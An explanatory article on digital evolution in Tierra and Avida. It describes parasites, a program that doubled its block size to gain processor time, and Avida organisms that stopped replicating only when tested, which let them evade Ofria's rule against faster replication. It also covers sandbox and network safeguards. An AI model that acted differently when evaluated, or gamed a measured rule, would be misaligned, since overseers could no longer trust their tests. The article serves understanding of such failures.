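# Digital evolution experiments in which evolved programs got around the experimenters' constraints

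## How programs evolve in a computer, and how experimenters constrain them

In digital evolution, a computer copies, alters and selects digital genetic material. Biologists use it to study evolution under conditions they control, and engineers use it to search for designs. In several well-known experiments, the evolving programs, which had no goals, satisfied a rule without doing what the experimenter intended, or survived a rule meant to remove them.

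### Copying, mutation and selection in software

Evolution can happen without DNA. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it happens wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and some variants compete better than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes his account in its introduction. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 version as perhaps the most cited. Lewontin's version also explicitly requires heredity, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they reproduce.

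Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a population in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but the population still evolves because one variant breeds twice as fast. Much of the competition between programs is over copying speed, so *fitness* has to mean how many copies a variant leaves relative to its competitors over the same period.

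In digital evolution, the *genome* is a list of instructions or numbers. In the simplest systems, a supervising program copies the list from one place in memory to another. In others, the genome is itself a program that includes the instructions for copying itself, and researchers call such a program a *digital organism*. Programs in Avida, a research platform that Ofria and Wilke describe in *Avida*, work this way. A program allocates a new block of memory, then runs a loop that copies its own instructions into the block one at a time. A final command splits off the block as a separate program.

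The copy command is designed to make errors. With a probability that the experimenter sets, it writes a random instruction instead of the right one. This change is called a *mutation*, and it happens regardless of whether it helps. Avida can also insert or delete an instruction as the offspring splits off, or alter programs that are already running. A parent with a badly built copying loop may also skip part of itself or copy a part twice, even if the experimenter hasn't introduced any errors.

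In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray calls ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any random change breaks the program. He therefore ran the self-copying programs of Tierra, an early system he built, on a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose instructions have no meaning outside it. He gave this machine a small language designed to tolerate mutation. Avida takes a similar approach. Every string of Avida instructions is a legal program, though most random strings do nothing useful.

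Selection occurs because memory is limited. Once memory is full, a new program can enter only by replacing an old one, and in Avida's default set-up this is the only way a program dies. A variant that copies itself more often comes to occupy more of the available places, and its offspring inherit the changes that let it do so.

### Why researchers call it real evolution

Many people in the field insist that this is evolution and not a simulation of it. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes the two by what the data in the computer represent. Each record in a simulation of mosquitoes represents a mosquito, but the data in a system of self-copying programs represent nothing other than themselves. The programs themselves multiply, and a program is gone when another overwrites it. The International Society for Artificial Life's *Introduction to Digital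 Evolution* adds that nobody would call the evolution of plants a simulation of the evolution of animals, although the two processes work on different material.

Ofria and Wilke have a more practical reason. When population geneticists simulate evolution, they usually build in the same assumptions as their equations, so these simulations can reveal algebra mistakes or the effects of chance but cannot test the assumptions. With digital organisms, experimenters don't specify in advance which programs will do well. Avida's default language has 26 instructions, so a genome of 100 instructions has about 3 × 10<sup>141</sup> possible forms. A population can try only a tiny fraction of them, and repeated runs arrive at different solutions.

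Others qualify the claim. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits others, and that which properties are relevant depends on practical purposes. On that view, Tierra and Avida simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that calling a study an experiment or a simulation does not by itself determine how much anyone can learn from it.

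Parke's caution seems right. The label "real evolution" does not establish that bacteria would do what an Avida program did. But resemblance to bacteria hardly matters to the narrower question of whether selection can produce programs that get around a rule. The rule operated on the same machine as the programs, and programs it should have stopped kept multiplying.

### Fitness functions and open competition

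In engineering work the experimenter normally decides what gets copied, by writing a *fitness function*, a score that picks out the candidates to breed from. Ofria and Wilke give the usual recipe:

1. Generate random candidate solutions.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep a subset, chosen largely by score.
4. Vary the survivors, by random changes or by recombining parts of them.
5. Go back to the scoring step, and stop when some candidate is good enough.

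Lehman and colleagues use the example of a legged robot. The experimenter wants a stable gait, so the function measures how far the robot walks before it falls. The candidates play no part in their own reproduction. The algorithm breeds from the controllers that got farthest, as horse breeders mate the fastest horses.

Alternatively, the experimenter can set no target, put a self-copying program into a limited memory, share out processor time, and let the population run. A program's fitness is then the number of copies it ends up with. Ray preferred this arrangement and thought that artificial selection could never be as creative. A score favours only what its designer thought to measure. When programs compete openly, they are part of each other's environment, and selection favours anything that gets a program copied, including ways of exploiting its neighbours that no experimenter would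 have thought to reward.

Most definitions of digital evolution exclude searches guided by a score, according to the International Society for Artificial Life, but Lehman and colleagues include them. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about constraints, because programs have got around rules in systems both with and without a guiding score.

Experimenters can also combine self-replication with rewards they choose. Avida's programs compete for space and have to copy themselves, but the experimenter can give extra processor speed to any program that carries out a chosen calculation, such as a logical operation on the numbers it reads in. A program with twice the speed rating of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time, but it still has to use that extra time to copy itself.

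### The arithmetic of selection

The same sum describes how a variant spreads under either arrangement. Suppose a variant makes up a fraction *p* of the population and leaves *w* copies for every one that an ordinary program leaves. In the next generation the variant contributes *pw* and the ordinary programs contribute 1 − *p*. The variant's new share is *pw* divided by the total, *pw* + (1 − *p*). That total is also the average fitness of the population, which gives the formula that the University of British Columbia's *Selection Part 1* derives for its students:

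**new frequency = old frequency × variant's fitness ÷ mean fitness**

A variant with a 10 per cent advantage leaves 11 copies where its competitors leave 10. If it starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the mean fitness is 0.001 × 1.1 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.0001, and the variant's new frequency is 0.001 × 1.1 ÷ 1.0001, or just under 1.1 in 1,000.

The ratio of variant to ordinary programs is easier to follow over many generations. As the notes for ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* show, dividing one type's equation by the other's cancels the mean fitness, so the ratio grows by the same factor every generation, here 1.1. It starts at 1 to 999 and has to grow 999-fold before the two types are equally common. Since 1.1 to the 73rd power is about 1,050, the variant is in the majority after 73 generations.

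| Generation | Variant's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 10.5% |
| 75 | 56% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 125 | 99.3% |

While the variant is rare, nearly all its competitors are ordinary programs, and its share grows by almost a tenth each generation. Once it is common, it competes mostly with its own copies, and its growth slows. Ofria and Wilke report that a desktop computer of the time could run a population of 10,000 Avida programs for 20,000 generations in a day, so the 73 generations would take about five minutes.

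The formula leaves out luck, and LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* notes the same of its own version. In a population of 10,000, a share of 1 in 1,000 is ten programs, but a new mutation starts in only one. Ofria and Wilke note that when newborn programs overwrite a randomly chosen neighbour, about half of all programs die before copying themselves. A useful mutation may therefore have to arise several times before it spreads.

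The formula contains only frequencies and fitnesses, not the purpose of a rule. A rule can affect the outcome by changing how many copies each variant leaves. Two variants that leave the same number of copies under the rule will fare equally well, even if only one of them does what the experimenter intended.

### Scoring rules, removal rules and boundaries

Experimenters constrain evolving programs in different ways, and it helps to have a name for each. The examples here are invented.

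A **scoring rule** specifies what earns a reward. Fitness functions and bonuses of processor time are both scoring rules. Suppose an experimenter evolves heating controllers for a simulated house and awards a point for every minute in which the hall thermometer reads 20 degrees. A controller that keeps the hall at 20 degrees but leaves the bedrooms freezing gets full marks. It has found a *loophole*, a way to satisfy a rule as written while defeating its purpose.

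A **removal rule** deletes programs that have a stated property. Suppose an experimenter deletes every program longer than 100 instructions to stop any one *lineage* (a line of ancestors and descendants) from crowding out the rest. A lineage of 50-instruction programs can still crowd out the rest, because the rule doesn't delete them and twice as many fit in the memory as programs at the limit. Removal rules can also create strong selection pressure. If a rule deletes nearly every program, a variant that escapes deletion has an advantage far larger than 10 per cent.

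A **boundary** limits what a program can read, write or run. For example, each program might have its own block of memory, and the virtual machine's write command might accept only addresses inside that block. Overwriting a neighbour would free up space and might give a program a large reproductive advantage, but no sequence of instructions can do it. Mutation therefore can't produce a program that overwrites its neighbours, however strongly selection would favour one.

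Ray's virtual computer was a boundary in this sense, and safety was the most urgent reason he gave for it. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate. Programs that run only on a virtual machine are just data to the real machine, no more of a threat than a word processor's text file. This argument is good as long as the software that implements the boundary has no exploitable fault. A bug in the imaginary write command would make overwriting a neighbour rare instead of impossible, and the worked example started from just such a rare variant with an advantage.

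### "Cheating" and "playing dead"

Accounts of these experiments often use words for human conduct. Lehman and colleagues write of evolution discovering a "cheat", and describe programs that stopped copying themselves during a test as "playing dead". Ray writes of organisms free to "invent their own fitness functions". These phrases describe what the experimenters saw and don't imply that the programs have minds.

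The vocabulary of intent is hard to give up because the accurate description is so long. A random change altered what a program did, the altered program left more copies under the existing rule, and its descendants became common. The program doesn't have to know about the rule, want to survive it or expect a test at any step. Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative, but they say outright that it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. To have intent, an agent would need to represent an outcome and use that representation to choose how to reach it. Copying, mutation and selection can all happen without such a representation.

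## Tierra: parasites, cheaters and a boundary that held

Thomas Ray was a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware when he wrote Tierra. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls that he expected to spend years redesigning the virtual machine and its first program. He let the program run freely for the first time on the night of 3 January 1990, and took two years to describe and publish what evolved.

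Some of the programs ran their neighbours' code, some took over their neighbours' processors, and at least one collected twice the processor time it should have received for its length. Whether any of this broke the rules depends on what Tierra allowed.

### The memory, the queues and the ancestor

Tierra's memory, which Ray calls the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. The language has 32 instructions, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping a bit always turns one legal instruction into another.

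Each program has its own virtual processor with four registers (slots that hold one number each), a short stack of saved numbers, and an instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction to run. A program owns the block of memory it was created in and can request one more block for an offspring. Only the owner can write in these blocks, but any program can read or run the instructions in them. Ray compares this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane. Parasites later depended on this access to other programs' instructions.

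The programs take turns to run, and the experimenter sets how the length of a turn depends on a program's size. If every turn is equally long, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. If turn length is proportional to program size, length by itself brings no advantage. If turn length grows more than proportionally with size, long programs are favoured.

Tierra also has a "reaper", Ray's name for the rule that deletes programs once the memory is about 80 per cent full. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always deletes the one at the top. A program that makes an error moves up one place, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. Two instructions are hard to carry out without an error, and a program that succeeds with one of them can move down a place. Programs therefore tend to die of old age, and badly built ones die sooner. The reaper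 frees a dead program's memory but does not erase the instructions in it.

Ray built several kinds of random error into Tierra. The system flips one bit somewhere in memory for roughly every 10,000 instructions it executes, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Most instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one. These wrong results can lead a program to build an offspring that differs from itself, though they don't alter a genome directly.

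Tierra's most unusual feature is how a program finds its way around memory. Its jump instructions use a *template* instead of the numerical address used in ordinary machine code. A template is a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 makes the system search outwards for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and the program carries on from there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind to whatever matching shape they meet. He usually limited the search to 200 to 400 instructions, several times the length of a typical program, and the search can continue past the edge of the program's own block.

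Ray wrote only one program by hand, the 80-instruction "ancestor". It works as follows:

1. It searches backwards for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It requests a block of that length for an offspring.
4. It calls its copy procedure, marked by the pattern 1100, which copies the whole program one instruction at a time.
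5. It splits off the offspring, which gets its own processor, and goes back to step 3.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and each later copy takes 813. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, about 375 of these programs and their unfinished offspring fill the memory to the threshold, and the reaper starts operating.

### From parasites to cheaters

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) shows how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the pattern 1100, which marks the copy procedure. If that instruction changes from 0 to 1, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation searches forwards for its end, stops too early and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring contains only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copy procedure.

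The 45-instruction program can't reproduce alone. When it calls a copy procedure, the search for one continues into the surrounding memory. If an intact program lies within range, the short program's instruction pointer moves into that program's copy procedure and runs it. The registers still hold the short program's address and length, so the procedure copies the short program. A return instruction then sends the pointer back, and the short program splits off its offspring.

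The host keeps its own processor and its instructions stay intact, so the parasite harms it only by competing for space. When both get equal turns to run, the parasite competes better because it has only slightly more than half as many instructions to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

The parasites could not take over completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their calls failed, and these failures counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue. Hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. In one trial, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and only the eight shortest survived 30 million instructions. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths survived, counting the parasite.

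Evolution produced 79-instruction hosts that parasites could not exploit. Ray tested one type by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two of them. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, but it persisted indefinitely alongside the ancestor. Parasites of 51 instructions later overcame the resistance in some host populations. The successful type descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin. Fourteen other 51-instruction parasites failed against the same host. These results come from competition trials, and Ray did not work out which instructions made a host resistant or let a parasite overcome that resistance.

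He did trace the next step in the code. A *hyper-parasite* is a host that gains from being parasitised. The example he dissected has 80 instructions and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. Two changes matter:

- Its copy procedure doesn't end with a return instruction. It jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, so a visiting parasite's pointer never goes home.
- It measures itself again after every reproduction, which the ancestor does not do, and loads its own address and length into the registers.

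The registers belong to whichever processor is running the code. When a parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite's address and length replace the parasite's in those registers. The processor copies the parasite once and from then on copies the hyper-parasite. With two processors, the hyper-parasite can build two offspring at once, as Ray illustrates in *hyper-parasites* (1996).

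In his 1993 account, Ray calls these programs "deceptive hosts" that feed parasites "mis-information". In the code, one number has overwritten another in a register.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left populations of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could copy themselves only in groups, because each needed a similar program just before it in memory. To measure itself again, such a program has to get back to its own beginning, but the pattern it jumps to is at the end of its genome. The jump lands on the matching pattern at the end of the neighbour, and execution continues from there into the start of the program that jumped.

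Ray suggests that selection favoured this dependence because it allowed the programs to become smaller. They were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. They had shortened their templates from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible patterns, and catching one another's jumps helped them manage with so few. The explanation fits the code, but Ray says only that this appears to be what happened.

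A program of 27 instructions, which Ray calls a *cheater*, could also exploit the gap between two group-living programs by lying where the pointer passed through. The cheater loaded its own address and length into the registers and sent the pointer into the next program at a point after the measuring step. That program's processor then copied the cheater. The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions.

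### How programs responded to the settings

The parasites in this sequence evolved under a setting that favoured small programs. A program could shrink quickly by leaving out the copy procedure, so the setting indirectly favoured parasites.

Programs that could still copy themselves unaided also shrank. The smallest had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, less than a fifth as many as the ancestor. In other runs with the same settings but different random numbers, programs shrank no further than 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray let the runs continue. Ray concludes that evolution had reached forms that could not easily evolve into better ones.

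When Ray favoured large programs instead, genomes usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, but in one run they passed 23,000. Under the neutral setting, where a program's turn was proportional to its size, genome lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between about 400 and 800 within another million or two.

Programs shrank fastest when a mutation hit each line of descent about once in four generations. At higher rates, many populations died out. Two others died out after long runs in which Ray had not changed the mutation rate. Their genomes had grown to as many as 1,400 instructions, and longer genomes are more likely to pick up errors during copying. Ray thinks it had probably become difficult for any genome to produce an accurate copy.

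The reaper seems to have worked as intended. A program might have delayed its deletion by repeating the instructions that moved it down the queue, but *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes no lineage that did so. The 22-instruction program did make an error that the reaper penalized. Its command to split off an offspring comes near the start of its code, so the first attempt comes before it has made one and fails. This moves it at most one place closer to deletion, which is evidently too small a penalty to hold back a short program that copies itself so quickly.

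### Exploiting neighbours and defeating rules

Parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters broke none of the constraints Ray had set. Parasites got around their hosts' resistance, and cheaters got around an arrangement among their neighbours, but Ray had let programs run one another's code and expected them to use whatever the operating system permitted. His 1991 paper cites a warning from the theorist Peter Cariani that devices which evolve their own criteria would be poor tools for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours. Ray had given Tierra's programs no task, so there was no purpose for them to diverge from.

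Programs in one run also evolved a new way to measure their length, which later accounts often mention and Ray confirms. These programs had no pattern to mark their end. Instead, they found their beginning and a pattern in their middle, subtracted one address from the other, and doubled the result. This gave the correct length, and no rule required programs to calculate it in a particular way.

Some programs also reportedly misstated their size to get more processor time. This case does involve a rule, and Ray documents it in an appendix that lists part of the code. He had let a run continue for fifteen billion instructions under the neutral setting, which gave each program turns of as many instructions as its size. The system took a program's size to be the size of its allocated block, which normally equals the length of its genome. A program he examined at the end of the run had 36 instructions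 but doubled that number before requesting memory for its offspring, so each offspring had a block of 72 and got turns of 72 instructions.

The program also used the doubled number to count down while copying. If the count fell by one for each instruction copied, the program would copy 36 surplus instructions and waste the extra time. The evolved program instead lowers the count by two for each instruction copied, so the count reaches zero after 36 instructions.

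Ray gives enough figures to work out the gain. With the additional counting, the copying loop executes six instructions for each one it copies. Copying the genome therefore takes 36 × 6 = 216 executed instructions, or three turns of 72. Ray notes that the loop would need only five without the additional counting, so a program with an accurate block would need 36 × 5 = 180, or five turns of 36.

| Program | Genome | Block | Executed per instruction copied | Turns needed to copy the genome |
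|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Evolved program with an accurate block | 36 | 36 | 5 | 5 |
| Evolved program as found | 36 | 72 | 6 | 3 |

The middle row is hypothetical. The figures cover only the copying loop, but they show why doubling the block could benefit the program even though it slowed the loop.

The program did occupy a block of 72, and the system measured the block correctly, so it would be misleading to say that the program "lied" about its size. The neutral setting was meant to ensure that an instruction's chance of being run didn't depend on the size of the program containing it. The doubled block was a loophole because it gave each instruction in the evolved program twice the processor time it would have had in a block that fitted. The evidence is one program from one run that Ray did not follow in detail, so it shows that such a program evolved and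 reproduced, but not how it arose or how often similar programs do.

Ray also confirms the last report, that evolution continued after he had switched mutation off. In his 1993 essay, he writes that he turned off mutation to stop evolution and "the creatures evolved anyway". His technical papers add that evolution without mutation is possible only after a complex community has formed. A run that starts without mutation doesn't evolve, because every program is an identical copy of the ancestor.

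The new variation came from the parasites, whose sloppy copying moved pieces of code from one program to another and rearranged genomes on a large scale. Ray had not worked out the mechanism in detail, but he thought parasites probably could not distinguish living programs from dead or half-finished ones, whose instructions were also in memory with their templates intact.

Switching off mutation stopped the random changes to bits, as intended, but it didn't stop evolution. Nothing suggests that selection had favoured the mixing of code because it got round the setting. The parasites had spread because they copied themselves quickly, and the mixing was a side effect. Ray wrote that the programs had "taken their own destiny into their own hands", but he regained control fairly easily. In later experiments where he wanted a fixed set of types, he also required offspring to match their parents.

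### The virtual machine and the networked version

The virtual machine was a different kind of constraint. To run a program, Tierra reads five bits, looks up which of the 32 instructions they stand for, and carries out a fixed routine. The routines do arithmetic on registers, search the memory for patterns, copy an instruction within the memory, allocate a block or split off an offspring. The original language had no input or output instructions, so a program could not open a file or send anything to another computer. A mutated program is still a sequence of these 32 instructions, so mutation could not supply selection with a program that acted outside the memory.

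The rule against writing in another program's block also held. Hyper-parasites took over parasites without changing any instructions in the parasites' genomes. They changed the numbers in a parasite's registers, which they could do because its processor was running the hyper-parasite's code. In the same runs, programs evolved to make extensive use of their permission to read and run a neighbour's code, but none evolved a way to overwrite it.

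Ray had adopted the virtual machine mainly as a precaution against viruses, but he recognized that the precaution might be unnecessary, because real machine code might be too brittle to evolve to any significant extent. The virtual machine that contained the programs also provided the language that allowed them to evolve.

On a single computer, a simple program of 20 to 60 instructions that copied itself quickly would always beat a more complicated one. To give the programs far more room, Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, asked thousands of people to run Tierra in the background on their own machines. Programs could then move between machines in search of spare processor time. He imagined that some might migrate around the planet each day to stay on its dark side, where most users would be asleep.

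A program that travels over the internet needs some way to send itself, so the absence of output instructions could no longer guarantee safety. Ray instead proposed that the Tierra software on each machine interpret a program's commands to communicate and pass the data only to other copies of Tierra. The software itself would not evolve, and the programs would have no direct access to the real network.

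Ray compared the system to electronic mail. He argued that the people who write messages are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no problems on the network because they are only data. As with the original virtual machine, this holds only while the software has no exploitable fault, and the software would now include the code that unpacked travelling programs on every participating machine. Sun Microsystems had hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project, but he had not yet done so when the proposal was written.

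Ray also planned hard limits on how much each program could send, so that a mutant could not flood the network. If the total load was still too high, he would charge programs for access "so that they will evolve to minimize their access". Unlike the hard limits, which set a boundary, the charge would act as a scoring rule, favouring programs that reduced whatever the system counted as access. The program with the doubled block is a reason to be careful about how the system counts it.

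The proposal also allowed some programs to leave the virtual machine. Ray hoped that people would find useful programs in the reserve and domesticate them, as farmers had domesticated wild plants. Before release, breeders would probably "neuter" the programs so that they could no longer copy themselves, and users would run them without mutation. Users might then translate them into faster code that ran directly on ordinary computers. The virtual machine would no longer contain these translated programs, so safety would depend on their being unable to copy themselves or mutate.

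The networked version of Tierra did run, and *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes what evolved there from a more elaborate ancestor. That ancestor grew into ten "cells", or threads, which ran different parts of the same genome. Two handled reproduction and eight gathered data. The programs the paper describes ran inside the Tierra network, and there is no known report of one running outside it.

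## Avida: organisms that stopped replicating when they were tested

Ray gave Tierra's programs no task. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami began using Tierra to evolve programs that could solve simple math problems, such as adding two numbers. He monitored each program's inputs and outputs and rewarded correct answers with extra processor time. Tierra limited what he could do with this idea, and in 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started to build Avida, as Ofria and Wilke recount.

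Ofria later wrote a rule to stop an Avida population from replicating any faster. The population got faster anyway, because organisms had evolved that replicated normally among their neighbours but stopped replicating when his software tested them.

### Inputs, rewards and processor speed

An Avida population usually lives on a grid, with one organism in each cell. By default, organisms can't read or overwrite one another's genomes, which rules out parasites like Tierra's.

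Each organism can read numbers, work on them in its registers and output a result. The standard set-up rewards nine logical functions, which work on numbers bit by bit. The function AND, for example, gives a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1, so the inputs 1100 and 1010 give 1000. Avida checks only that an output is correct for the inputs the organism received, not how the organism computed it, and organisms have evolved many different ways of computing the same function.

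Avida sets an organism's processor speed at the start of each round of replication and keeps it fixed until the offspring splits off. Parent and offspring then both get a speed based on the functions the parent computed in that round. Computing a function takes time that the organism could have spent copying itself, so it benefits the organism only if the reward of a faster processor more than makes up for the delay.

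### The research behind the test

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are very frequent. In a blog post about the episode, *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) identifies this as the research that Claus Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues published in 2001.

The researchers took 40 strains of organisms that had already evolved in Avida. They let each strain evolve for another 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one, which produced 40 pairs of closely related strains. In most pairs, the strain that evolved at the high rate replicated more slowly. The researchers then made the strains in each pair compete at the same mutation rate.

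The team included only pairs in which the strain from the low mutation rate was clearly faster. When mutations were rare, the faster strain consistently won. In every pair, the slower strain could win if mutations were frequent enough, because it was more robust: its mutated offspring were more likely to keep replicating well.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast strain makes 10 offspring in the time a slow strain makes 7. Mutations stop four in five of the fast strain's mutated offspring from replicating, but only one in five of the slow strain's.

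| Offspring with a mutation | Working offspring, fast strain | Working offspring, slow strain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The team called the effect "survival of the flattest". In a landscape of possible genomes where height represents fitness, the robust strain sits on a low, flat hill, where mutations reduce fitness only slightly, while the fast strain sits on a high, steep one. Researchers later extended the work to phage, viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

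Rewarded functions complicate this kind of study because a lineage at a high mutation rate can do better either by becoming more robust or by evolving a new function that makes it run faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to block every mutation that increased an organism's replication rate and leave the others alone.

Avida makes such interventions easy. In another experiment, Ofria and Wilke reversed every mutation that made no difference to fitness and kept the helpful and harmful ones, which nobody could do with a natural population.

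### The first test and the organisms that halted

Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria's rule worked:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured its replication rate.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

This removal rule was meant to keep replication rates from rising. The rates stayed level at first but later began to climb, and it took Ofria some time to find out why.

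The test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, while organisms in the population received varying ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read the test's numbers. The system kept them because their measured replication rate was zero, which was no faster than any parent's. In the population, they read other numbers, computed the rewarded functions and replicated faster than their ancestors had.

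The loophole in the rule came from the assumption that an organism that failed to replicate was harmless. This was reasonable because mutations often break programs, and a broken program can't raise the population's replication rate and only occupies a cell until a newborn organism overwrites it.

A test also can't easily tell a broken program from one that has stopped. Ofria and Wilke explain that Avida's test environment runs an organism until it produces a working offspring or a time limit expires. The limit is necessary because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem). When time runs out, Avida assumes that the organism is dead, so an organism that stops only on certain inputs gets the same result as one that never replicates.

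Neither Lehman and colleagues' paper nor earlier reports of the episode include the organisms' code, so the mechanism is unknown. But an Avida organism holds its inputs in registers, and some instructions compare the numbers in two registers and act on the result, so a mutation could make replication depend on the inputs the organism had read.

The organisms could have evolved to stop replicating during the test before they evolved faster replication. A mutation that made an organism stop replicating when given the test's numbers, but changed nothing else, would let it pass the test and replicate in the population about as well as its parent. If it left descendants, any that later evolved a rewarded function would also stop replicating during the test, and the system would keep them. The level period followed by a rise fits this sequence, but it fits a long wait for one rare mutation that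 did both equally well.

The rule may even have helped preserve the response. Lehman and colleagues don't specify where the system measured the parent's rate. If it used the same test environment, a parent that stopped there had a rate of zero. A mutant offspring that had lost the response would replicate in the test and count as faster than its parent, so the system would delete it.

### Random inputs and part-time performance

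Ofria's first fix was to draw the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the population's, so the inputs no longer indicated whether an organism was in the test or the population. An organism that stopped replicating when it read certain numbers would now stop just as often in the population, where stopping meant fewer offspring.

The repair slowed the rise in replication rates but did not stop it, and the organisms now computed the rewarded functions only some of the time. In an example given by Lehman and colleagues, an organism that computes a function half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test without showing the faster replication that the function brings. If it passes, it can compute the function in the population and benefit from it.

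The random inputs could supply the element of chance. For instance, an organism that computed a function only when its first input was odd would do so about half the time. It would follow the same pattern in the test as in the population, so it would not need to distinguish between them.

The fix had removed the information that identified the test, but the test still measured a brief sample of each mutant's behaviour. Some mutants passed by luck and stayed in the population, where the same behaviour made them replicate faster.

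### A model of how often to perform the task

A simple model, which is not part of Ofria's account, illustrates why an intermediate frequency can do best. Suppose a mutant computes a rewarded function with probability *q* in each round of replication, and its parent never does.

The system deletes a mutant that computes the function during the test, so the mutant passes with probability 1 − *q*. In the population, it computes the function in a fraction *q* of its rounds. If computing it every round would give an advantage of *s*, the mutant's average advantage is *sq*.

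A new mutant starts as a single organism and may die out by bad luck. When its advantage is small, its chance of avoiding this is roughly proportional to the advantage. To become established, it must pass the test and then avoid dying out, so the two chances multiply:

**chance of becoming established ∝ (1 − *q*) × *q***

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The advantage *s* drops out because it is the same for every value of *q*.

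| How often the mutant computes the function (*q*) | Chance of passing the test (1 − *q*) | *q*(1 − *q*) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A mutant that never computes the function always passes but gains nothing. One that always computes it would gain the most if the system didn't always delete it. *q*(1 − *q*) is largest at *q* = ½, where its slope, 1 − 2*q*, is zero, so a mutant has the best chance if it computes the function half the time.

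The result depends on several assumptions:

- The test covers one round of replication, and computing the function in that round always leads to deletion.
- Whether the mutant computes the function in one round doesn't affect whether it does so in the next.
- Mutations produce every value of *q* equally often.
- The advantage is small, and the delay before a reward takes effect makes no difference.
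- The lineage has to pass the test only once.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The system tests only offspring that carry a mutation, but at the mutation rates Ofria was studying, most do. If the system recorded the parent's faster rate, mutated offspring that match it will pass. If it recorded the slow rate from the parent's own lucky test, it will delete any mutated offspring that computes the function during its test.

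In the extreme version of the second case, every offspring has a mutation and faces the test. In each generation a fraction 1 − *q* of the offspring survive, and the lineage replicates 1 + *sq* times as fast as its competitors. Its numbers therefore change by a factor of (1 − *q*)(1 + *sq*) relative to theirs.

This factor is greater than 1 only if *s*(1 − *q*) is greater than 1, so the function would have to more than double the replication rate to be worth computing at any frequency. The best frequency is then ½ − 1/(2*s*), which is always below one half. For a function that quadruples the rate, *s* is 3 and the best frequency is one third.

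Repeated testing therefore favours organisms that compute the function less often, and it eliminates the benefit when the reward is modest. Lehman and colleagues offer one half only as an example and don't report how often Ofria's organisms computed the functions. The model can therefore explain why computing them only some of the time would spread, but it can't be checked against what he saw.

### Measuring replication in the population

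Ofria's second fix worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage as the population ran and had the system eliminate any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

After this change, an organism could no longer behave one way while the system measured it and another way while it competed for space, because the system now measured the same replication that would have given it an advantage. Random performance no longer helped either, because an organism that got through one round by luck would still be subject to the rule in the next.

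Measuring in the population instead of a separate test also removed differences between the two environments that remained after inputs were randomized. Ofria and Wilke acknowledge that Avida's test environments don't properly reproduce the supply of limited resources, and that they leave out interactions between organisms because they run only one at a time. Nothing suggests that organisms exploited either difference in this episode.

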